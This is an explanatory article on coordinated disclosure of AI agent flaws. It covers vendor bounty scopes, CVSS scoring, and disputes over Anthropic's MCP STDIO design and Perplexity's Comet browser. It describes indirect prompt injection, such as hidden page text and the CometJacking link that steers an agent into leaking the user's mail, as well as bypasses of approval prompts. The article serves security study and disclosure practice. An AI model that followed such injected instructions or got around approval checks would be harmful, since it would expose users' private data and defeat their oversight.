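# Coordinated disclosure of AI agent vulnerabilities and disputes over whether the vendor's fix is adequate

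## What is coordinated disclosure, and what does it assume about software?

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw that an outsider finds in a product. The finder, who may be a person or an organisation, reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes or operates the product and can change it. The vendor gets time to work on a fix, and then one or both sides publish the details. The practice developed around ordinary software, but security researchers now also use it for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read data and take actions such as running commands or sending mail. With agents, the two sides often agree on what happened but disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability, how serious it is, and whether the vendor's change fixed it. Much of that disagreement comes from assumptions about software that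 are older than agents.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It defines a vulnerability, in the Software Engineering Institute's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a flaw that lets a calendar program read your bank statements counts as a vulnerability even if no written rule forbids it. But people can honestly disagree about what an implicit policy was.

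### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose a finder discovers that in version 4.1 of a note-taking program, anyone who receives one shared note can open every other note in the same folder. The finder sends a private report to the vendor's security address with the version number, the steps to reproduce the problem and a sentence on why it matters. The vendor acknowledges the report, and both sides then keep the flaw private for a period known as the embargo.

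The next step is triage, in which someone at the vendor follows the steps, confirms that the notes open, and decides how urgently the company should act. Many vendors rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns an assessor's answers to a fixed set of questions into a severity score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to click on something, and how much secrecy or control the victim loses.

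A developer then discovers that the program checks permission once for the folder but not for each note, adds the missing check, and releases version 4.2. The finder installs 4.2 and repeats the original steps. This retest is easy to skip, but the table of duties in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* makes the person who reported the flaw responsible for confirming the fix. Retesting guards against faulty patches. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, recalls several occasions when a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

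The flaw also needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that lets the vendor, the finder and a hospital's IT department know they are talking about the same bug. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are vendors that label flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists.

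On release day, the vendor publishes an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected and fixed versions and tells users to update, though some may not. The finder publishes an account with the technical detail the same day or some weeks later.

Vendors run two kinds of programme to receive such reports. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a vulnerability disclosure programme can offer finders recognition and some protection from legal action, and a bug bounty programme also pays them. Both kinds normally have a scope, the set of products and kinds of flaw for which the vendor accepts reports, and this scope varies a good deal among AI vendors.

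Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor warning and time to fix flaws, often for less than it would cost to find them with its own staff. In return, the vendor has to triage the reports. Cybersecurity Dive described software developers struggling with large numbers of reports, some of them completely inaccurate, and participants at a 2026 conference told the organisers that their workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The finder gets credit, perhaps a payment, and a better chance that a fix reaches users, who bear the risk throughout, mostly without knowing it. In exchange, the finder gives up some control over timing and may see a rival publish the same discovery first. Studies reviewed by Piao and colleagues record other complaints: slow replies, arguments over severity, little feedback and, for some academics, open hostility.

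### From full disclosure to the ninety-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that finders and vendors reached after a long dispute. Advocates of full disclosure published all the details of a vulnerability immediately, often on public mailing lists. They argued that users had a right to know and that vendors fixed only what embarrassed them. Many vendors wanted finders to stay silent until a patch was ready, however long that took.

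CERT/CC worked between the two camps, and its guide accepts part of each one's argument. Announcing a flaw that has no remedy can give attackers the advantage, but people who run a vulnerable system cannot protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one with better and worse solutions but no right ones. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* notes that the term has changed from "responsible disclosure" to "coordinated disclosure" and stresses that at least two parties have to work together.

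Two international standards cover coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure itself, meaning how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, the vendor's internal work between those steps. CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111, and an earlier version of the CVE Program rules advised CNAs to conform to both standards where they could. Neither standard specifies how long a finder should wait before making a vulnerability public.

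Google's Project Zero researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed, so the team began attaching a 90-day deadline to its reports. Microsoft and Apple complained when Google published flaws in Windows and Mac OS that they had not yet fixed, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened*. In February 2015, Google (2015) added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled.

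The current policy, which Project Zero calls 90+30, dates from Willis (2021). The vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the details come out on day 90. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47, which leads to publication on day 77. If the vendor releases the patch during a grace period after day 90, publication falls on day 120. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the 90 days shrink to 7 and the grace period to 3. Willis expected to shorten the schedule to 84+28 in 2022, but in late 2026 it is still 90+30. Another rule from 2021 affects disputes over fixes. If Project Zero finds a variant of a flaw it has already reported (a different input or route that produces the same harm through the same weakness),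 it adds the variant to the old report, and the vendor gets no new deadline.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls, but not the technical details. This policy is a trial meant to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products that other companies build on that supplier's code (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports from 2026 that had passed their deadline without a fix, five about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

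By Project Zero's own count, vendors met its 90-day deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws subject to it up to July 2025, and the team published the other 95 without a patch. That rate may overstate how well deadlines work in general, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those from finders who set no deadline. The team defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by pointing out that a typical report covers only one step of a full exploit, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. It makes an exception for design flaws and logic bugs, which take little extra work to exploit. Many agent flaws look more like these, since the whole attack may be a paragraph of English.

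### The parts of an agent, and how a web page can instruct one

An AI agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and checks. When a user asks for something, the harness sends the model the request, the vendor's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page. The harness checks whether the current permission mode allows this and may ask the user to approve it. If the request is allowed, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. These steps repeat until the task is done.

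Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about sourdough. The page's owner has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI assistant to finish with a fact about otters. The agent returns a reasonably accurate summary that ends with a fact about otters. This is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent follows them. The page's owner did not have to break into any system. The model received the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of words, and because it had been trained to follow instructions, it followed the page owner's as well as the user's.

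An otter is harmless, but if the same agent can also read private mail and send messages, a stranger's sentence on a web page may be able to make it use those tools, which clearly raises a security question.

It is less clear what to call the underlying weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of weakness types, has an entry for prompt injection that concerns improper neutralisation, roughly a failure to make untrusted input harmless while assembling the text for the model. According to a note in the entry, indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as building prompts from third-party sources that the developer should not have trusted.

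### Where agents strain the practice

Some people who work on disclosure foresaw difficulties before agents were in wide use. Spring and Householder (2021), both at CERT/CC, used a thought experiment in which flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE identifiers to ask what would have to change at each stage from discovery to response. For agents, the difficulties center on four assumptions that the note-taking program satisfied without anyone noticing.

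**Coordinated disclosure assumes that the affected version can be named.** The sharing bug, for example, was in version 4.1 and absent from 4.2. Under the CVE Program rules, a record must identify at least one affected product, with details such as its name, versions or dates, and should list the fixed versions. For an agent, the finder tests a configuration, meaning the model, harness version, permission mode, tools, account type and settings together, and no single version number identifies it. The vendor can also replace the model on its servers overnight without the user installing anything.

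Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need the model, its version, the access channel and the location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The CVE rules do make some room for hosted products, with a special tag and with dates as an alternative to versions. A date fixes when the test happened, which is useful, but it doesn't tell a later reader what was running. (Project Zero's 30 days for installing patches also lose most of their point when the vendor can change the product for its users from its own servers.)

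**The flaw reproduces on demand.** Triage of the sharing bug took one attempt, but a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same web page may divert an agent in one run and have no effect in the next. Finders therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. If that rate is 10%, a vendor employee who tries the attack five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing, and may close the report in good faith. Likewise, five clean runs after a fix don't show that it worked, because that result is more likely than not even if the vendor changed nothing.

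Ordinary programs also have intermittent bugs, often ones that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and these have always been hard to triage. But a developer who finds the faulty lines of code can usually explain why the bug comes and goes. When a model follows instructions on a web page in one run out of ten, there may be no such lines.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix removes the cause of a vulnerability. If version 4.2 of a program adds a permission check, anyone with the source code can read the check and see why the old attack steps fail. CVE rules rely on the same idea, since a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should treat vulnerabilities as separate if a vendor could fix each independently. With prompt injection, the nearest thing to a cause may be a learned tendency, which a developer couldn't delete from any one place in the model's billions of weights. The vendor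 can still block a phrase, train the model further, require the user's approval before the agent sends mail, or remove the mail tool. All of these count as remediation, but they leave very different amounts of the problem behind.

Under the CVE Program's rules, when an ordinary fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep using the old identifier. The program's rule about imperfect defences is harder to apply to AI agents. Under that rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A vendor might answer an injection report with a filter that catches most hostile text, and the finder might then get through by rewording the attack. On one reading, the finder has found nothing new, even though the user's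 mail is in the same danger as before.

**One party owns the product.** A single company wrote the note-taking program and could change it. With an agent, one company may have trained the model, a second may have written the harness, a third the connection to the mail service, and the customer's own administrator may have chosen the permissions. When an injection works, the harness's vendor can blame the model for following the injected instructions, the model's developer can blame the harness for giving the model so much power, and both may be right.

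Under the CVE rules, several products can inherit a flaw by using another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. If there is none, they all share one. Applying this rule to agents requires deciding whether there is a secure way to let a model with powerful tools read untrusted text, which is close to the question in dispute. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers asked them where to send flaws that affected several developers at once, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms. The FLARE-AI system is meant to replace those forms with one submission. Since July 2026 it has also fed into CERT/CC's case-handling platform, and CERT/CC staff can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security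 gap across AI platforms*.

Shared ownership is not new either. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that affected much of the computer industry, were published 216 days after they were reported. This was one of only ten cases, out of 2,103, in which Project Zero extended its deadline.

### Ordinary bugs in agents

Many flaws in agents raise none of these difficulties. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, its AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. For example, a harness that should confine an agent to one project folder might compare file paths carelessly, so that a path of a certain form leads outside the folder. The finder can name the harness version and reproduce the bug every time, a developer can correct the comparison, and one company owns the code. The fix is the same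 whether or not a language model requested the file.

Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI flaws. On the first, these flaws are special because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data and fall outside the threats that security teams traditionally plan for. On the second, outcomes are what matter, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database query or a language model. The CVE rules lean towards the second view, at least in that a CNA may not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the use of AI.

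The outcome view seems right about what deserves a report, but it is less helpful afterwards, especially when one report contains both kinds of flaw. For example, a hidden instruction might cause the model to request a command, and a bug in the harness might then let the command run without the user's approval. The vendor can fix the approval bug completely and truthfully say so, while the model still follows hidden instructions as often as before.

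## Which failures of AI agents do vendors accept as vulnerabilities?

If a report describes both a model that obeys a hidden instruction and a harness that skips the user's approval, the vendor will probably accept the harness bug. Whether it also accepts the model's behavior as a vulnerability depends mostly on who is harmed. Most of the largest vendors accept prompt injection when a stranger can use it to take a user's data or act in the user's name, but reject reports from people who only made a model misbehave in their own session. Many other vendors have no written rule about prompt injection, and some have no address for reports.

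### What 264 vendors put in writing

The broadest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who combined nine AI-related product lists from the market research company Gartner into a list of 264 companies. They looked for a way to report a flaw to each company by checking security.txt files (a standard place for a website's security contact), the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, search engines and the company's own site. They found none for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran disclosure programmes without payment, and the remaining 8% gave little more than an email address.

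The researchers divided each of the remaining 168 policy documents by its subheadings into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and then searched for AI terms. Only 48 companies, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws. The team drew 422 passages from those companies' policies, and two members independently coded the same 100 to check that they understood the categories the same way. They mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and the first author coded the rest. The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025.

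The policies mentioned particular AI flaws as in or out of scope 140 times. The counts for seven kinds of flaw follow. Model extraction here means copying a model by studying its answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own restrictions, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
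|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Flaws were most often in scope when the policy named the security property they broke, for example by letting one customer read another's data. Of these mentions, 91% were in scope. "Prompt injection" refers to a method, which can lead to anything from a harmless, irrelevant answer to stolen email, so it isn't surprising that vendors disagree about whether it is in scope.

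The percentages are less reliable than they look. The 71% for prompt injection means 10 mentions out of 14, so at most ten of the 264 vendors had said in writing that they would accept such reports. If two vendors changed their minds, the rate would move to 57% or 86%. Piao and colleagues also give 17% for hallucination in their introduction but 14% later, and their counts support the lower figure.

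The vendors fall into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) tell people who find AI flaws where to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite such reports. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, offer a separate channel without payment. The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The other 103 (39%) are labelled "restrictive", although 96 of them have no reporting channel at all and only seven, among them Tripadvisor, explicitly refuse AI reports.

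Some vendors explained their exclusions. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model. Five objected that finders could not reproduce the behaviour consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two doubted they could patch the behaviour.

Published policies don't show how vendors handle the reports they receive. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had a policy that didn't mention AI, yet it patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Anthropic was among the nine most welcoming vendors, but in 2026 it declined a widely publicised report about its own protocol. Ten companies also ran private programmes whose rules outsiders cannot read. Learning how vendors decide would require counts of reports received, accepted and fixed. Piao and colleagues used only public texts, and they suggest interviewing bug hunters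 next.

### The rules of four large vendors

Several of the largest vendors have changed their programmes since the study's data ended. Google announced a programme for AI flaws on 6 October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* and SecurityWeek describe its rules. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for failures that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme and directed finders to its bug bounty, which got new rules the same day. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which began in October 2023 and was last revised on 7 April 2026, relies on a separate classification of AI flaws that Microsoft was still using in June.

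| Vendor and date of rules | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks, false statements, harmful text | Actions by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | No mention by name | Out of scope, with a separate address for reports | Ways around the approval prompt for commands are in scope; the results of automatic file edits are the user's responsibility |
| OpenAI, 25 March 2026 | In scope if an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, with harm or a leak as the result | Jailbreaks out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns | In scope if the harm is plausible and material |
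| Google, 6 October 2025 | Out of scope on its own; in scope as a means of stealing data or causing a harmful action | Outside the programme; users send feedback from within the product | In scope, for example a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door |
| Microsoft, 7 April 2026 | Out of scope if it affects only the attacker | Separate route for reports about content | In scope if an attacker can act with another user's privileges; usually no award if the victim must do something extensive or unlikely |

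Whether Google accepts a failure as a vulnerability depends mostly on who the victim is. Google's scope table (2023) included injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* later gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, there may be endlessly many jailbreaks, and it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. The 2nd and 3rd reasons apply equally to hidden instructions on a web page, which can also be worded in endless ways and are just as hard to compare. Only the first reason distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect injections, so it must be the main reason for treating them differently.

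Kotsovinos and Flynn also give a practical reason for excluding complaints about content from the bounty. Google's safety staff need details such as the model version and the user's context to diagnose the model's behaviour and retrain it. Feedback sent from inside the product includes these details, but a bounty report may not.

OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes some attacks that would work well in practice. If a hidden instruction on a page succeeds 40% of the time and 1,000 people's agents read the page, about 400 of the agents will follow it, but the attack still won't meet the threshold. OpenAI also doesn't specify how many trials the finder should run. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-trial tests. The threshold makes more sense for triage, because an employee who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of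 seeing it work at least once.

Even so, the programme is a considerable change for OpenAI. In July 2024 its security bounty excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI's stated reason was that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It now invites reports of indirect prompt injection, although that still isn't a discrete bug it can fix directly.

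Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". The phrase introduces a programme that accepted reports of such risks, and Google's point was that it often shouldn't switch these features off, but should add protections against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues, who took their paper's title from the rules, treat the phrase as a reason for refusing reports about content. It is better evidence of the remedies Google expected to use than of the reports it refused.

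Anthropic's rules depend more on what the user permitted. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for approval before it runs a command, and Anthropic treats a way to bypass that prompt as a vulnerability. In auto-accept-edits mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for that outcome.

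A finder can also report a real vulnerability and get nothing because the vendor already knows about the general weakness. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broad repair for approval bypasses, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair would cover them. Microsoft typically gives no award for patterns it is already investigating broadly. These rules keep vendors from paying repeatedly for one weakness, but a finder cannot check in advance whether the coming repair will stop a particular bypass.

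Vendors also disagree about whether to pay for reports that lead only to a new warning in the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for one. Microsoft excluded such reports, and flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely, from awards in the Microsoft 365 Copilot programme it ran in February and March 2026.

### What the closing labels mean

Vendors usually close a refused report with a short label. "Out of scope" means the product or the kind of flaw falls outside the programme. The flaw may still be real, and Microsoft may still pay for it under its standard award policy. "Informative" or "informational" generally means the vendor accepts the facts but sees no need for a security fix. OpenAI's 2024 rules offered no payment for informational findings.

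"Not applicable" is harsher, because the vendor is denying that the report contains a valid security issue. Anthropic reserves the right to use it for false positives and for theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. A finder who has sent a working demonstration may well take offence. When a vendor answers "intended behaviour", it agrees that the product did what the finder described but says it designed the product that way. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI gave this answer in advance to anyone who reported that ChatGPT could run Python code inside its sandbox, a closed-off environment built for the purpose.

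None of these labels clearly frees the finder to publish. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid finders to disclose a vulnerability's existence or details without the company's written confirmation, and make no exception for closed reports. It is safer to ask for that confirmation even when Anthropic has decided that the report doesn't describe a vulnerability and the rule therefore arguably doesn't apply, because its promise not to take legal action covers only finders who, in its judgment, made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. OpenAI's 2024 rules similarly required finders to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

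Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions about biological threats. The same jailbreak would be out of scope in Anthropic's main bounty. The program also has the strictest terms. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need express permission to discuss even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already resolved.

An embargo normally ends when the vendor releases a fix. If the vendor decides not to fix the flaw, there is no release date to wait for, and users stay exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. Anthropic's main bounty still lets finders report similar flaws to other organisations, which helps when several agents share a weakness.

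### Two refused reports

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. STDIO, one of its connection types, links programs on the same computer. The harness starts the tool program by running a command from its configuration, and the two then exchange text. If an application lets an outsider influence that configuration, the outsider may be able to choose which command runs.

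In 2026 OX Security reported that it had used this weakness to run commands on six live platforms, and that the same root cause had led to more than ten high- or critical-severity CVEs. OX counted over 7,000 exposed servers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports up to 200,000 server instances and more than 150 million downloads of the affected software. The larger numbers measure how widely people use MCP, and many of those installations may never pass a stranger's text into a configuration.

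Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic called the STDIO design a secure default and considered developers responsible for sanitising input (rejecting or cleaning dangerous text before using it). OX replied, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that leaving security to each developer was "a structural failure that guarantees vulnerability at scale". OX has a commercial interest, since its own product now flags such configurations for customers, but the makers of other products accepted more than 30 of its disclosures.

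The second case concerns Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. Users can connect Comet to services such as email and calendars. In August 2025 the security company LayerX found that the address in a link could carry instructions to the agent, and named the attack CometJacking. According to LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, an attacker could use one such link to steal sensitive data that Comet had handled, such as an email the user had asked it to rewrite, even if the page itself contained nothing malicious. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, told Security Boulevard that LayerX had built a working demonstration (*Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity*, 2025).

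LayerX sent Perplexity a report about prompt injection on 27 August and another about data theft the next day. Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked both "not applicable", according to CyberInsider. That reply doesn't explain Perplexity's reasoning. Valasys Media calls it Perplexity's "initial" response and mentions a patch, so the company may have changed its mind, though the evidence is thin.

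Filing the two halves separately may not have helped LayerX. A triager who reads only the first report sees a model following odd instructions, because the second report describes the harm. Bounty rules such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's also forbid finders to attack other people's accounts, so finders always demonstrate an attack on an account of their own. A hurried triager can mistake this for the self-inflicted misbehaviour that vendors exclude. The finder therefore has to explain in the report that in a real attack the link's author and the mailbox's owner would be different people.

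If LayerX described the attack accurately, it would have a good chance of being accepted as a vulnerability under the other vendors' current rules. Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. OpenAI covers attacks that hijack its browser agent, provided they work at least half the time, and Microsoft's classification includes injections that extract another user's data. Google and OpenAI launched their programmes after August 2025, so there was no settled industry standard when Perplexity closed the reports, but the label it gave them is harder to defend now.

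LayerX called the attack "zero-click", but the victim apparently has to open the link or reach it through a redirect. That may lower the severity, but it doesn't remove the security impact.

### How well the reasons for refusal hold up

**The behaviour is expected.** OpenAI gave a version of this answer, "working as designed", to a report about its coding agent Codex. The answer is accurate for MCP, since STDIO exists to start local programs, and configuration files that name a program to run are common in software development. But CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes breaches of an implicit security policy, so the designer's expectations alone can't settle the question. If a visitor to a website can run commands on the server by filling in a form, the protocol has behaved as Anthropic expected, but the website's owner didn't expect the application to allow this. A report against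 the application is clearly valid, while a report against the protocol needs further argument.

The defence fails sooner for Comet. A browser might reasonably accept a question through a link, as search engines do, but hardly any user would expect the link to make the browser collect their mail for a stranger.

Vendors sometimes reject a report on the grounds that the attack relies on trust the user granted. Perplexity argued along these lines in a separate dispute with the security company SquareX, which had claimed that Perplexity's Comet browser contained a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, the company calls the claims "entirely false" and says the interface requires developer mode, the user's consent and manual installation of software. SquareX answered that Perplexity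 had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration, and that outside researchers had replicated the attack. If the attack needs all three steps, Perplexity has a reasonable case, because few people would complete them by accident.

That reasoning doesn't apply to CometJacking. People who connected their mail to Comet trusted Perplexity's agent with it, but they hadn't decided to trust whoever sent the link. To apply the same reasoning, Perplexity would have to argue that connecting a mailbox means agreeing to let the agent follow instructions in any web address.

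For MCP, the answer varies by product. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but the attack required user action in all of them except Windsurf. If that action was approving a command that the user could read and understand, the vendor can fairly say that the user accepted the risk. That defence is weaker if the approval prompt hid the command or the user did not know that a configuration could contain one.

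**The customer must configure it safely.** Anthropic's position on MCP rests mainly on this argument, and Cursor has made a similar appeal to shared responsibility. The argument has a sound basis, because the application's developer knows which text comes from strangers and which from an administrator, while the protocol receives only a command. The CVE rules are also consistent with this view, since they give separate identifiers to products that could have used the shared functionality securely. OX's findings led to more than ten CVEs, which suggests that the bodies assigning them considered at least some of the flaws to be mistakes in individual products.

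When dozens of developers make the same mistake, the default is probably a poor one, even if each developer could have avoided it. OX proposed several changes to the protocol and its official software kits, including a list of permitted commands, a sandbox for commands and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on. The list might achieve less than it seems to, because some ordinary programs, such as language interpreters, will run any code they receive. The dangerous mode looks more promising, because it would keep every current use possible while making the risk harder to overlook.

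The argument is very weak in Comet's case. A user could disconnect the mailbox, but reading mail is one of Comet's intended uses.

Vendors may reject a report because the feature involved was never a security boundary, meaning a protection that the product is supposed to maintain against attackers. Microsoft, for example, does not consider extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives its model, to be a vulnerability. Because Microsoft has published this position, developers know not to put passwords in system prompts, and finders know not to spend time trying to extract them.

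Anthropic can likewise argue that STDIO was never meant to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and that the application has to do so before it writes the configuration. This position is coherent, but it protects users only if developers who build on MCP know that the separation is their responsibility, and OX's results suggest that many did not. Perplexity would have a harder time making the same argument. Browsers have long prevented one website from reading a user's data on another, and people open strangers' links partly because of that protection. If Comet's agent fetches private mail on instructions in a link, it bypasses a protection that users already relied on, whether or not Perplexity promised to maintain it.

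## Why do vendors and finders rate the same flaw differently?

Once a vendor accepts that a report describes a vulnerability, someone has to decide how severe it is, usually by calculating a CVSS score. The answers to a set of standard questions determine the score, so people who disagree about it must have answered at least one question differently. Several of the questions are hard to answer when the flaw is in an agent, and changing the answer to one of them can move the flaw from high severity to medium.

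### One flaw, four possible scores

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make an agent send its user's private files to a stranger. The stranger works over the internet, needs no account on the user's system, and can read the files but not change them. In its *User Guide* (2019) to CVSS 3.1, FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, gives a conventional example with the same answers to CVSS's questions: a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The score is 7.5.

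When a flaw's effects stay within one system, CVSS 3.1 adds a figure for harm to a figure for ease of attack. A serious loss of confidentiality, with no loss of integrity (the attacker can't alter data) or availability (the service keeps running), gives a harm figure of 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The figure for ease is 8.22 multiplied by 0.85 for an attack over the network, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.85 for needing no user action, which gives 3.89. The sum is just under 7.5, and the formula rounds it up to 7.5.

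In the CVSS v3 exploitability formula, the user interaction factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 if a user has to act, and the attack complexity factor drops from 0.77 to 0.44 if the attack is complex.

| Must a user act? | Attack complexity | Harm | Ease of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Yes | Low | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| No | High | 3.60 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Yes | High | 3.60 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

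A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and one from 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium". Only the first row counts as high, even though the stranger gets the same files in all four rows.

Vendors and finders can disagree about whether asking an agent to summarize a page counts as a user action. A vendor can point out that nothing happens until the user makes the request. The finder can reply that reading pages is what the agent is for, and that the user did nothing careless and couldn't see the instructions hidden in the page. Both are right, but CVSS scores user interaction by whether another person has to take part, regardless of blame, so the vendor has the better case when a person starts the task.

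The answer changes when the agent starts by itself, for example when the harness passes it every new email or bug report. The stranger then sets off the whole attack by sending a message, and the score goes back up to 7.5. The same model and hidden text can therefore get different scores in two configurations.

The newer standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), divides user action into two kinds. "Passive" means limited, involuntary involvement, such as visiting a website that an attacker has modified. "Active" means specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a security warning. Asking for a summary looks passive, while approving an agent's request to run a command looks active. The active rating is harder to defend when the request was misleading. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes an approval prompt that named one file when the agent was about to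 write to another, and argues that nobody can give informed consent based on inaccurate information. An assessor following the definitions literally would still mark the click as active and lower the score, even though the product caused the user's mistake.

Vendors and finders may disagree about the complexity of an attack that works only some of the time. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines complexity as low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. An injection that works once in ten attempts seems to fit the second definition, because the attacker doesn't control how the model picks its words. CVSS version 2 had a middle setting for "somewhat specialized" conditions, according to CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*. Version 3.1 has only low and high, so an attack that works half the time must be rated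 one or the other.

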